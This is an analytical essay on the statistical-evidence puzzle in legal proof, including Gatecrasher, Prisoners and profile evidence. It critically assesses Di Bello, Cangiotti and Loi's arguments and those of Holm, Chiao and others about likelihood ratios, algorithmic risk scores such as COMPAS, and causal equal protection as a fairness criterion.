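# Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi on Statistical Evidence and Algorithmic Decisions

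## The puzzle of statistical evidence and how it reaches algorithms

In the theory of legal proof, statistical evidence is evidence about how common something is in a group, offered to prove something about one member. Since the 1970s, philosophers and legal scholars have debated why a verdict based on such evidence alone seems wrong, even when the figures make guilt or liability very probable. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello of Arizona State University, the mathematician Nicolò Cangiotti and the philosopher Michele Loi draw on this debate to assess algorithmic predictions, such as forecasts of where crime will happen. They ask what makes it wrong to act against someone on evidence that is accurate on average. They argue that the fault lies in three problems evidence can have, not in statistics as such: it may concern a type of offence rather than the act in question, it may expose people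 to a greater risk of mistaken judgment because of their race or class, or it may count as evidence only because society is unjust.

### Gatecrashers and prisoners

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the standard example, known as Gatecrasher, in 1977. Schauer (2021) remarks in *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* that almost all of the hundreds of later articles concentrate on it. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets (Cohen's wording, quoted in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, 2015), so a spectator who paid has no stub to show. The management picks one spectator at random and sues for the price of entry.

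The chance that this person did not pay is 501 in 1,000. A civil claimant ordinarily need only show that the claim is more probable than not, so the management should win. Yet, as Cohen put it, "our intuitions of justice revolt" against such an award. By the same reasoning, the management could sue all 1,000 people in the stands and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid.

The puzzle also arises when the margin is not slim, as in the case called Prisoners, which goes back to a 1979 article by the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. One takes no part, and nothing shows which one. For any prisoner the probability of guilt is 0.99, well above the roughly 90 per cent that Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, give as the usual reading of "beyond reasonable doubt". Most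 scholars would still not convict a prisoner on this evidence.

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, names the prisoner Hank and adds a variant in which an eyewitness who is right 95 per cent of the time testifies that Hank joined in. A conviction now seems acceptable, although 95 is less than 99, so something other than the size of the number must explain the difference. The evidence in the first version is usually called naked statistical evidence, meaning evidence that consists only of a frequency in a group to which the person belongs.

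Steele and Colyvan are not convinced by these stories. They point out that convicting one prisoner out of a hundred equally likely culprits is unfair for reasons that have nothing to do with statistics. When the question is whether to convict all hundred, they no longer have the intuition against convicting. They also suspect that readers never fully accept that nobody could find better evidence, such as video of the yard. If they are right, the two stories are a weak basis for a general case against statistical judgment, by courts or by software.

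### Some terms

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, call evidence probative of guilt if considering it should rationally raise one's degree of belief in guilt. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With E for the evidence, G for guilt and I for innocence:

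$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid I)}$$

A ratio above one means that the evidence raises the probability of guilt, and a ratio of exactly one means that it makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an entry that Di Bello wrote with Rafal Urbaniak, gives the rule for using it, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

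Suppose the witness against Hank would accuse him with probability 0.95 if he were guilty and 0.05 if he were innocent, a likelihood ratio of 19. Her testimony brings the probability of guilt to 95 per cent if the jury starts from even odds, and above 99.9 per cent if it starts from the 99-to-1 odds of the yard. The contrast between the witness and the statistic therefore holds only if the jury hears her testimony without the statistic, a condition that is easy to overlook when the two cases are told in the usual way.

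Profiling evidence is narrower than naked statistical evidence. It shows that a person has stable traits, such as age, upbringing or a criminal record, that are more common among people who commit a given type of offence. Di Bello and colleagues add that the correlation must be causally plausible. Merely walking down a pavement where everyone else is dealing drugs does not give you a drug dealer's profile. For the same reason, they exclude Gatecrasher and Prisoners in a footnote, since having a seat at the rodeo or being in the yard is linked to the wrong only incidentally. Their 2026 paper's conclusions about profiles therefore do not settle how the court should decide Gatecrasher.

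Evidence can also be predictive or diagnostic, depending on the direction of causation. Predictive evidence comes before the outcome and makes it more likely, as low income or a motive may do. Diagnostic evidence is an effect of the outcome, such as a fingerprint, camera footage or a witness's memory. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that people feel less uneasy about diagnostic evidence, but they do not want courts to admit only that kind, because predictive evidence often helps to explain what happened and why. An algorithm that forecasts what someone will do next year has no diagnostic evidence of it, since the event has not yet left any traces.

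### From the courtroom to the bank

Holm compares Hank's case to a bank's lending decisions. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't tell in advance who they are, so it uses an algorithm that analyzes employment status, credit history and demographic data. If the algorithm is well calibrated, a score of 9 out of 10 means that nine in ten people with that pattern of features have the property in question. Holm holds that this is the same inference as in the yard case, because in both cases the decision-maker assigns a person to a reference group and relies on that group's rate.

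His argument against relying on such scores alone starts from merit, in a thin sense. Some property of the applicant makes it right to give them the loan, in this case that they will repay it. A lender who cannot observe this property should lend if and only if the lender is justified in believing that the applicant has it. Purely statistical evidence does not justify that belief, so lenders should not allocate loans on such evidence alone.

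Holm uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's account of blame to explain why a lender needs belief and not just a high enough probability. Suppose your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You may not blame Jake on that ground, and it wouldn't make sense to blame him ten-elevenths as much as a proven thief. You blame someone only if you believe they did it, and how much you then blame them depends on how bad the act was. Holm thinks allocation has the same two parts, a yes-or-no judgment about whether the applicant merits the loan and then a judgment about what follows. He argues that statistics cannot ground the yes-or-no judgment, partly by appealing to lotteries. Someone with one ticket in a million should be extremely confident of losing, but many epistemologists hold that they should not flatly believe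 the ticket has lost.

The comparison with blame is the part most open to doubt. A lender who charges interest according to risk does not obviously settle what the applicant is like before lending. To show that merit differs from the likelihood of merit, Holm changes the property in his example to having a full-time job, which the bank had on file but lost when a computer broke. Somebody could check whether the applicant has a job now, but repayment lies in the future. A human loan officer who needed something better than probabilities to justify believing that the applicant will repay would face much the same difficulty as the algorithm.

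Holm himself considers an objection about accuracy. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked whether you would rather your children live under a criminal justice system that convicts only on epistemically respectable evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose fewer wrongful convictions. By the same reasoning, if an algorithm gets more loan decisions right, a bank should use it regardless of what kind of evidence it supplies.

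Holm replies that accuracy alone does not make such a decision legitimate. He argues that a decision about what someone merits is a judgment about what the world is like, and people have reason to accept it only if it rests on evidence fit for such a judgment. The accuracy view replaces the judgment with a bet. In one of his cases, however, a country short of eye specialists uses software to screen diabetic patients' retinas, and a patient with a low score has to wait twelve months for another screening. His argument seems to rule this out, a conclusion he finds "hard to accept". He therefore treats the lack of proper evidence as a pro tanto reason against using the algorithm, which other considerations can outweigh. So the argument no longer rules out algorithmic lending, but it does require the bank to justify it.

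### Two dissents

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, starts from the same unease but does not share it. He traces it to what he calls the Powerful Intuition, that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you. He objects that ordinary judgment doesn't meet this standard either. A judge at a bail hearing who considers an arrestee's age, demeanour, record and lack of steady work is also generalising from other people, but she relies on her own experience rather than tested data. Moreover, the court at a bail hearing has to assess risk, so somebody has to prove a probability.

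Chiao also disputes the idea that the figure in Prisoners cannot separate the guilty from the innocent. Suppose the initial suspects are the 100 people in the yard and another 9,900 in the town. The rule "convict whoever was in the yard" then catches all 99 attackers, convicts one innocent person and clears 9,900. The rule looks useless only because the story begins after the investigators have ruled out everyone else. This is a fair point about the rule, though it does not help the innocent prisoner. Chiao also accepts that a method deserves no credit for clearing people whom nobody seriously suspected.

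Chiao concludes only that greater accuracy is always a reason in favour of a method, even where other values outweigh it. Holm, after his concession, could agree with that. They still disagree about whether the lack of individual evidence matters in itself, and Chiao finds no argument that gives it much weight.

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, keep the distinction between individual and merely statistical evidence but deny that all software provides only the latter. They adopt the philosopher Martin Smith's test of "normic support". Evidence passes if, were the claim it supports false, we would need an explanation for the evidence, such as tampering or a malfunction. The scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, fail this test. If someone with a high score never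 reoffends, no explanation is needed, because some people in every high-risk group never do. Such a score contributed to Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld in 2016.

Their other example is TrueAllele, a program for comparing DNA. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion for a match between Martell Chubbs and a trace from a 1977 murder scene. Schmidt and colleagues start with prior odds of 1 in 800,000, based on the approximate number of Black men in California at the time, and calculate odds of about two trillion to one that the trace was his. They argue that a court should read the match as an inference to the best explanation, because a single causal story accounts for everything if Chubbs left the trace, while the alternative requires an unknown culprit, a separate causal chain and an enormous coincidence. This is their reply to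 the objection that even this match might seem to be bare statistics, since a chance match would be astonishing but not abnormal in Smith's sense.

A sceptic may feel that the argument here depends mostly on the coincidence, and so is a matter of probability after all. In any case, the odds depend heavily on the chance of a random match. The first laboratory to analyse the trace put that chance at 1 in 10,000, which gives odds of only 1 to 80 in the same calculation. Schmidt and colleagues mention the discrepancy and assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele's figure was right.

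### Where the three authors part company

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi do not try to say when software output stops being merely statistical. In 2024 Di Bello and colleagues argued that "the statistical or quantitative nature of the evidence" could not explain the unease, because courts regularly admit statistics about the reliability of eyewitnesses and the rarity of DNA profiles. This point is sound but limited. The statistics in their examples help the court weigh a witness's testimony or a DNA trace, but Holm objects to evidence that consists only of a group frequency.

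Still, Holm's retina case suggests why the change of question is useful. Damage to the retina is an effect of the disease, so a scan is diagnostic evidence by Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi's definition, while an applicant's employment status is at best predictive evidence of repayment. Holm classes both scores as purely statistical, which obscures this difference.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi develop their alternative in three preprints. The first, from February 2024, treats the criminal trial as a classification algorithm and proposes causal equal protection, which requires that a protected or socially salient trait not cause a higher risk of being misclassified. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, October 2025) compares two algorithms for directing police patrols by considering whether each one's evidence would still be probative in a similar world without the relevant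 injustice. The February 2026 paper on profiling argues that a profile can support the generic hypothesis that a person commits some offence of a certain type, but not the specific hypothesis that they committed the offence in question.

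## Whether a profile is evidence about the case at hand

In their February 2026 paper, Di Bello and colleagues argue that a defendant's resemblance to people who commit burglaries is no evidence that the defendant committed the burglary charged. Other scholars who oppose the use of profiles in criminal trials usually concede that fitting a profile makes guilt more likely, and object on other grounds, such as fairness to defendants or the deterrent effect of verdicts. Di Bello and colleagues rely on ordinary probability, not on morality or a special theory of knowledge, so a reader can check their argument by arithmetic.

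### The sums in favour of profiling

Suppose that prior offenders commit 80 per cent of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1 per cent of its population. The police find a man with a record near the scene. If he is the burglar, the chance he has a record is 80 per cent. If he is not, the chance is about 1 per cent, because burglars are too few to change the population average much. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 80. If his shoe size matches the footprints, and that match alone would justify even odds of guilt, his record raises the probability from 50 to about 99 per cent (80/81).

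In the paper's real case, a jury convicted two Hmong brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, of drug offences after a parcel of opium arrived from Thailand. Di Bello and colleagues report that 95 per cent of smuggling cases in Minneapolis involved people of Hmong ancestry, who were 6 per cent of the population. That gives a ratio of about 15, enough to turn even odds into a probability above 90 per cent.

The figures are less straightforward in the appeal decision, the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994). The 95 per cent came from a customs supervisor who, when the prosecutor asked him for a percentage, replied "I'd estimate 95 percent". He was describing cases that his office had identified or investigated, and under cross-examination he said he meant opium bound for the Twin Cities. This parcel went to a rented flat in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, about 235 miles from the brothers'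 home, and bore the name "Tom Brown". The 6 per cent does not appear in the opinion.

The judges reversed the convictions, although they thought the evidence was sufficient to sustain them. They called the testimony about ethnicity "highly improper" and held that it violated due process and equal protection by inviting the jury to weigh the brothers' racial and cultural background. They agreed with an earlier court that such testimony is either irrelevant or more prejudicial than probative, but did not say which. The case is therefore good authority for keeping ethnicity away from a jury, but it does not settle whether the brothers' ancestry had any probative value.

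Di Bello and colleagues treat the denominator of the ratio, the chance that an innocent person fits the profile, as easy to estimate, but they overlook how the facts of the case change it. The brothers said they had rented the flat for another brother and two of his friends, who were also immigrants from Laos. Someone who innocently rents a flat for such people is much more likely to be Hmong than a random resident of Minneapolis. Once the jury knows about the flat, the correct denominator is well above 6 per cent, and the ratio falls well below 15.

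### Some burglary and this burglary

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi's own objection concerns the numerator. It rests on the distinction between the generic hypothesis that the defendant committed some burglary at some time and the specific hypothesis that the defendant committed this one. They argue that a criminal court must decide a specific hypothesis, which typically includes when, where and how the crime happened, and that evidence is probative of guilt only if it raises the probability of that hypothesis. In their view, profiling evidence does not raise it, "or does so minimally", so it is not probative of guilt.

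Most of the work goes into the third premise. Write F for fitting the profile and $G_s$ for specific guilt. The ratio that matters at trial is

$$\frac{P(F \mid G_s)}{P(F \mid \text{not } G_s)}$$

The denominator is still about 1 per cent, but Di Bello and colleagues argue that without data on the particular kind of burglary, the numerator is "effectively unknown", and so is the ratio. Burglaries differ in place, hour and method, and so do the people who commit them. Skilled lock-pickers who burgle a wealthy district by day may be a very different group from burglars as a whole. Di Bello and colleagues therefore reject using the 80 per cent for burglaries in general, which would bring back the ratio of 80. They also reject setting the numerator at 1 per cent on the ground that a criminal record is a lasting trait and a single night's burglary does not change who has one. That would make the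 ratio one and the record irrelevant.

An appendix illustrates this with four kinds of burglary, each making up a quarter of the total. The shares are invented, and prior offenders are again 1 per cent of the population.

| Kind of burglary | Burglars who are prior offenders | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, day | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, day | 90% | 90 |
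| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

A court that applied the overall figure to a daytime burglary in a wealthy area would get a ratio nearly twice the correct one. The overall figure applies to a particular case only if the share is much the same in every context or the context at hand is typical, and a court should not assume either without data. If the court does not know the context, the share could be anything from 40 to 95 per cent, so Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi think the ratio is effectively undefined.

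### What the example supports

These numbers do not support the conclusion. The ratio is at least 40 in all four contexts, so a record raises the probability of specific guilt in each of them. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 40 gives a probability of about 98 per cent and a ratio of 95 gives about 99, so not knowing the context makes very little difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to handle this kind of uncertainty, called sensitivity analysis, which tries a range of plausible values and checks whether the case still holds on those most favourable to the defendant, here a ratio of 40.

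The shares are invented, but real burglaries might include a context where only 1 per cent of the culprits have a record and the profile is irrelevant. If prior offenders commit 80 per cent of burglaries overall, however, that figure limits how common such contexts can be, even though it is coarse. Suppose a fraction *w* of burglaries happen in such contexts and every burglar elsewhere has a record. The overall share is then 0.01*w* + (1 − *w*), which reaches 80 per cent only if *w* is no more than 0.20/0.99, or about a fifth.

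Di Bello and colleagues introduce the 80 per cent as the share of burglaries that prior offenders commit, which is not the same as the share of burglars who have a record. If you draw one burglary at random from a complete list, the chance that a prior offender did it is 80 per cent. That is already a claim about a single burglary, though it doesn't specify any details of that burglary.

The relation between the two hypotheses points the same way. Anyone who committed this burglary has committed a burglary, so specific guilt entails generic guilt. With $G_g$ for generic guilt, it follows that

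$$\frac{P(G_s \mid F)}{P(G_s)} = \frac{P(G_g \mid F)}{P(G_g)} \times \frac{P(G_s \mid G_g, F)}{P(G_s \mid G_g)}$$

The left side is the factor by which the profile multiplies the probability of specific guilt. It equals the factor for generic guilt multiplied by a correction for how likely burglars with a record are to have committed this burglary, compared with burglars in general. For the daytime burglary in a wealthy area, the factor for generic guilt is 74 and the correction is 40/74, or about 0.54, so the factor for specific guilt is 40. The profile would be irrelevant only if burglars with a record were 74 times less likely than burglars in general to have committed this burglary.

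Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi come close to this point when they discuss combining evidence. They imagine one item that makes it 50 per cent likely that the defendant committed this burglary, and a second, infallible item showing that he has committed or will commit a burglary somewhere at some time. They write that "it is not clear how" the two together would raise the probability that he committed this one. But the second item does raise it if it establishes only that he commits at least one burglary in his life. Suppose that a tenth of the people in his position who are innocent of this burglary commit another. Before the second item arrives, there is a 50 per cent chance that he committed this burglary, a 5 per cent chance that he is guilty only of another, and a 45 per cent chance that he never commits one. The second item rules out the last possibility, so the probability that he committed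 this burglary rises to 50 out of 55, or about 91 per cent.

A criminal record, by contrast, proves generic guilt through a different burglary, and the defendant would have that conviction whether or not he committed this one. How much it should count against him depends on how often people with such records commit burglaries like this, compared with everyone else. Here Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi are right that a court needs more information to connect the record to this burglary.

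Their paper is also inconsistent about what the ratio is. They consider the idea that good evidence tracks the truth. A fingerprint would probably be missing if the defendant were innocent, whereas a profile would be there regardless. Yet a ratio above one is a minimal form of tracking, so a profile seems both to track the truth and not to. Di Bello and colleagues answer that it tracks generic guilt, while for specific guilt the ratio is "close to one". Setting the numerator at the population's rate gives that figure, but they had earlier said they lacked the information to do this. The difference matters for their conclusion because a court cannot tell what the profile is worth if the ratio is unknown, and only a ratio of one, or close to it, would show that the profile is worth nothing.

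### The witness nobody can question

The best defence of the argument is an analogy with eyewitnesses. A witness identifies the defendant, but nobody knows how far away she was, how good the light was, how long she looked or whether she was wearing her glasses. She may have had an excellent view or seen so little that her identification was no better than chance. Di Bello and colleagues hold that a court should acknowledge that it cannot tell whether her testimony is evidence at all, rather than assume she is as accurate as the average witness.

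This is persuasive for the witness because her ratio could be as low as one, whereas the range in the appendix stops at 40. The parties can also seek missing information. In *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough* (2021), Di Bello notes that general error rates for eyewitnesses are less worrying because lawyers can cross-examine the particular witness about distance and duration. When the evidence is a crime rate, they can ask an analyst for the rate among daytime burglaries in wealthy districts. If the analyst has it, the numerator is known, and the profile is strong evidence on the appendix's figures.

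Di Bello had made a similar claim in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the likelihood ratio in cases such as Prisoners is unknown, rather than one or above one, because it varies with the background information one considers. Urbaniak, Kowalewska and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence*, replied that this argument works only in a rather narrow context and does not quite fit the way expert witnesses must state their opinions. They also argued that, given the findings on the quality of eyewitness testimony, Di Bello's analysis would apply to eyewitnesses too, and so would not separate naked statistics from other evidence. They added that if reasonable but imprecise estimates of the risk of a mistaken conviction are enough, empirical studies often supply them about as well for statistical evidence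 as for any other kind.

Much of Urbaniak and colleagues' reply about naked statistics also applies to profiles. The 2026 analogy in effect incorporates their point about eyewitnesses, since it treats a witness under unknown conditions as no better than a profile. But their point about imprecise estimates still counts against the analogy, because "anywhere from 40% to 95%" is an imprecise but quite usable estimate.

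### Causes and motives

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi contrast profiles with case-specific evidence, which is presumed to have a causal link to a particular act at a particular time and place. If the police find John's fingerprints on packets of drugs in his suitcase, the prints are evidence about that act of trafficking. Case-specific evidence can still fit many people. If a witness saw a young man running from a burglary and the defendant is a young man, Di Bello and colleagues accept the inference from the sighting. If nobody saw anything, they reject an inference from the fact that young men commit more burglaries than older men, even though the trait fits the same thousands of people in both cases.

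A witness's report that the burglar was a young man and a profile of burglars as young men can have similar likelihood ratios. Suppose young men are 10 per cent of the local population. If the witness is certainly right, the burglar is certain to be a young man, and the ratio is 10. If young men commit 80 per cent of burglaries of exactly this kind, the ratio is 8. The probabilities barely differ, so the causal link has to explain why the two kinds of evidence seem different. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi suggest how it might when they discuss Smith's test of normic support. When fingerprints on a weapon turn out to be innocent, people want to know how they got there, because they had presumed a particular chain of events. They had presumed no such chain for someone who fits a profile, so there is none to explain if he turns out to be innocent. This is a good account of why the two feel different,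 but it is an argument about explanation, and Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi had set out to find the fault in the probabilities.

Under the causal criterion, evidence can be both predictive and case-specific. A documented conflict between the defendant and the victim is both, and courts accept evidence of motive even though it is predictive. Profiles therefore can't be suspect merely because they are predictive rather than diagnostic. A forecast could in principle rest on case-specific evidence too, such as threats against a named person.

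Di Bello took a more modest position in 2021. In his example, Feira and Viara are the only customers in a department store when an expensive dress disappears, and a search of their bags finds nothing. Feira has several arrests for stealing from department stores and a high score on a test of compulsivity. Di Bello stipulates that people like her steal 99 times out of 100 when unsupervised, and people like Viara once in 100. He accepts that Feira is "most likely the culprit" but would not convict her, because the figures would be the same for any store on any day. He calls them person-specific but not event-specific. The statistic in Prisoners has the opposite defect, because it concerns one particular attack but does not distinguish one prisoner from another.

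He claimed in 2021 that such evidence is not enough for a conviction because it is less specific than the accusation, but he did not say that it has no probative value. This weaker claim is consistent with the arithmetic, since a court can accept that a record multiplies the odds by 40 and still require evidence of what the defendant did that day.

### Decisions about the future

Some decisions don't need such a specific hypothesis. Di Bello and colleagues describe someone who becomes more alert on entering an area with a higher crime rate. In a second scene, the same person has just been robbed and sees two strangers nearby, Remus, whose ethnic attributes people associate with high-crime areas, and Dedus, whose background they associate with safer ones. With no other information, the victim asks Dedus to help restrain and search Remus. Di Bello and colleagues take no moral position on either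 act, but they hold that the alertness is only a precaution, whereas the search involves a judgment of guilt without evidence linking Remus to this robbery.

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may consider criminal history, age, employment and substance use, and people generally find profiles less troubling there than at trial. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi explain this in a similar way. They conjecture that it is partly because the judge has to estimate the chance of any future offence, not responsibility for a particular one, so the hypothesis is as generic as the evidence. This may explain why people accept profiles at bail hearings, but it does not show that a judge is right to detain someone on the basis of a profile.

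The 2026 paper does not apply the distinction to loans or jobs, and neither fits it neatly. Default on a loan seems specific in that it concerns one contract over a fixed term, but the lender does not need to establish when or why the borrower would stop paying, because any default counts. So lending is closer to bail than to a trial. Di Bello reached much the same view of lending in a 2021 footnote. In his example, a bank gives an applicant, Tera, a risk score of 3 (a 3 per cent chance of default) and sets its interest rate to match. He says the bank can do business without settling whether Tera will default. For Holm, the score would not be enough, because the lender needs a justified belief that Tera will repay.

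A bank's score based on all borrowers may still be very inaccurate for one type of loan, just as the overall ratio of 74 is inaccurate for burglaries in wealthy areas by day. This is a reason to use narrower data, and the bank can check the score against its own past loans of that type.

Job performance is more clearly generic, because it consists of conduct over months or years. Di Bello gives two examples of such patterns, a nurse on whose shifts unusually many patients die and a trader who moves prices by completing far fewer orders than is normal. He thinks statistics can support an accusation if it concerns the pattern and not a single death or trade. But those statistics describe the nurse's and the trader's own conduct, while a job applicant's profile describes how other people have performed. The distinction between generic and specific hypotheses does not capture that difference.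 It gives a reason to object if an employer uses a profile to decide which employee took money from the till last Friday, but not if the employer uses one to predict how well a candidate will work.

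## Whether the risk of error falls evenly

A profile can be unfair to the people who fit it even when it makes guilt more probable. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) argue that courts should exclude profile evidence for this reason. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of unemployed, drug-addicted men from broken homes go on to commit serious violence, compared with 0.1 per cent of people in general. A jury that weighs this correctly will more readily convict defendants who fit the description, so the innocent ones among them face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than innocent defendants who do not fit it.

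The argument depends on profiles being informative, because a stronger correlation widens the gap in risk. It is therefore hard to reconcile with the 2026 claim that a profile is not probative of guilt. A careful jury would ignore a profile with no probative value, so nobody would face an extra risk.

Di Bello and O'Neil call the right at stake equal protection (not the clause in the US Constitution). Innocent defendants should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. To show that people already care about this, Di Bello and O'Neil imagine a state that considers only the harm done by mistaken verdicts. In their example, guilty defendants without a college education reoffend more often, so acquitting them by mistake does more harm. The state therefore gives all defendants without a college education six jurors instead of twelve.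 An innocent defendant in this group could complain, even if six jurors still gave him adequate protection.

Stated so generally, the right covers too much. Suppose burglars leave footprints, and an innocent defendant wears a common shoe size. He is more likely to match a print than someone with unusually large feet, yet hardly anyone would call that unfair. Di Bello and O'Neil offer a partial answer: lawmakers cannot know in advance which size a burglar will leave, so this evidence could incriminate anyone, and a match in a common size should count for less. But even if each match counts for less, people with common sizes will still match more often.

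Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi avoid the problem by limiting the right to protected characteristics such as race, gender and religion. Di Bello and O'Neil had also objected to evidence of a past burglary or of a gene linked to aggression, but the narrower right covers such evidence only when it is connected with a protected characteristic.

### Equal rates and equal risks

Their 2024 paper treats a trial as a classification algorithm that sorts defendants into the convicted and the acquitted. The best-known fairness standard for such algorithms is classification parity, which requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. At a trial, the false positive rate is the share of innocent defendants whom the court convicts. Parity became prominent in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants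 as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. If groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalize both the error rates and the likelihood of reoffending at each score.

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks parity is not necessary for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Chance then sends the people to two rooms:

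| | Coins | People who get heads | Of these, wrongly predicted tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Room B | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 |

If heads stands for innocence, a court that followed the labels would convict one in ten innocent people from room A and four in ten from room B. The coins in room B are closer to even, so their owners are harder to judge. Still, nobody in room B would have received a different prediction in room A.

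The philosopher Robert Long makes the same point in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) with an example about grading. A professor grades two sections by identical criteria, and one section happens to have more papers that deserve an A. The error rates differ between the sections, but each student would have received the same grade in the other section.

Parity can also hold despite plain unfairness. Di Bello and colleagues adapt a case from the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who criticised parity in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In this case, a jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence. Biased prosecutors also charge Black people even on weak evidence, but white people only on strong evidence. Invented figures show how the two biases can cancel out. Suppose the jury convicts innocent Black defendants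 10 per cent of the time on weak evidence and 40 per cent on strong, and innocent white defendants at half those rates. If two-thirds of the innocent Black defendants face weak evidence and all the innocent white defendants face strong evidence, the court wrongly convicts 20 per cent of each group.

Di Bello and colleagues therefore replace group rates with individual risks. They define a person's risk as the probability that a court would convict that person if they were innocent, judged on the best information reasonably available to the system's designers. They compare a trial to tossing a weighted coin. A fair system uses the same coin for every innocent defendant, while the biased jury uses one weighted more heavily towards conviction when the defendant is Black.

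The result depends on where the comparison starts. If it covers only people already on trial, the average risk in my invented figures is again 20 per cent for both groups, which hides the bias. Di Bello and colleagues note that innocent Black people are also more likely to face trial. Starting the comparison before the charge shows the whole difference, since a Black defendant with weak evidence against him would not have been tried had he been white.

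### What changes along with the trait

Comparing two people's risks requires deciding which of their other traits to hold equal. Di Bello and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using two algorithms that label people as dangerous.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi adapt an example from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), in which an algorithm uses age but not religion. In one country most immigrants are Muslim, and since immigrants tend to be young, Muslims are younger on average than Christians. In another country most immigrants are Christian, and Christians are younger on average. The same algorithm then has a higher false positive rate for Muslims in the first country and for Christians in the second. A Muslim and a Christian of the same age face the same risk of error, and this seems to be the right comparison.

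The other algorithm uses income. Employers discriminate against a minority, so its members earn less, and poverty makes some of them more likely to break the law. Here too, two people with the same income face the same risk of error whatever group they belong to. But this comparison leaves out the discrimination. An innocent member of the minority whom the algorithm sends to preventive detention could say that he would probably have had a better job and gone free if he had not belonged to the minority.

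Causal graphs, which use arrows to show what influences what, separate the cases. In the income case the arrows form a chain:

$$\text{minority status} \rightarrow \text{income} \rightarrow \text{classification}$$

In the age case, age influences the classification, but religion does not influence age, since changing someone's religion would not change how old they are. Di Bello and colleagues propose to hold fixed whatever the algorithm uses, except for traits that the protected characteristic influences. Their principle, causal equal protection, forbids exposing people to a greater risk of misclassification *because* of a protected characteristic. The age-based algorithm satisfies this principle for religion but violates it for age wherever age is protected.

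Other researchers had already used causal graphs to study fairness. Matt Kusner and co-authors proposed counterfactual fairness. *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, by Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes this as the idea that a decision about someone should stay the same under an intervention on their protected attributes. Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam's path-specific version focuses on the causal paths that are morally objectionable, such as one that runs through discriminatory hiring.

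Di Bello and colleagues judge an algorithm's fairness by how it distributes the risk of error, not by whether race influences its decisions in an objectionable way. Suppose that people of some race earn less only because their culture places little value on a career. Nobody has wronged them, but an algorithm that treats low income as a sign of danger still puts the innocent among them at greater risk of being wrongly judged dangerous, so Di Bello and colleagues count it as unfair. They would also allow an algorithm to use race directly if doing so evened out the risks.

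### The formula and the evidence at a trial

For false positives, the principle comes to this equation:

$$P(C=1 \mid do[A=1],\, do[Y=0]) = P(C=1 \mid do[A=0],\, do[Y=0])$$

C is the classification, with 1 for a conviction. A is the protected characteristic, with 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't. Y is whether the person is actually guilty, with 0 for innocence. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes but lets its effects follow. So the equation means that if we made someone innocent and then switched the protected characteristic on or off, the chance of conviction should not change. A matching equation with Y = 1 and C = 0 covers false acquittals.

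Classification parity has the same shape without the interventions:

$$P(C=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=0) = P(C=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=0)$$

This compares the innocent people one finds in each group, along with everything else that happens to distinguish them.

Causal equal protection works best with diagnostic evidence, which the crime itself produces. Suppose discrimination lowers the incomes of people of one race, so more of them turn to burglary. More of them will leave footprints at crime scenes, and courts will convict more of them. But race affects the verdict only through guilt. Once we set a defendant's guilt to "innocent", changing his race doesn't affect whose footprints the police find, so the equation holds.

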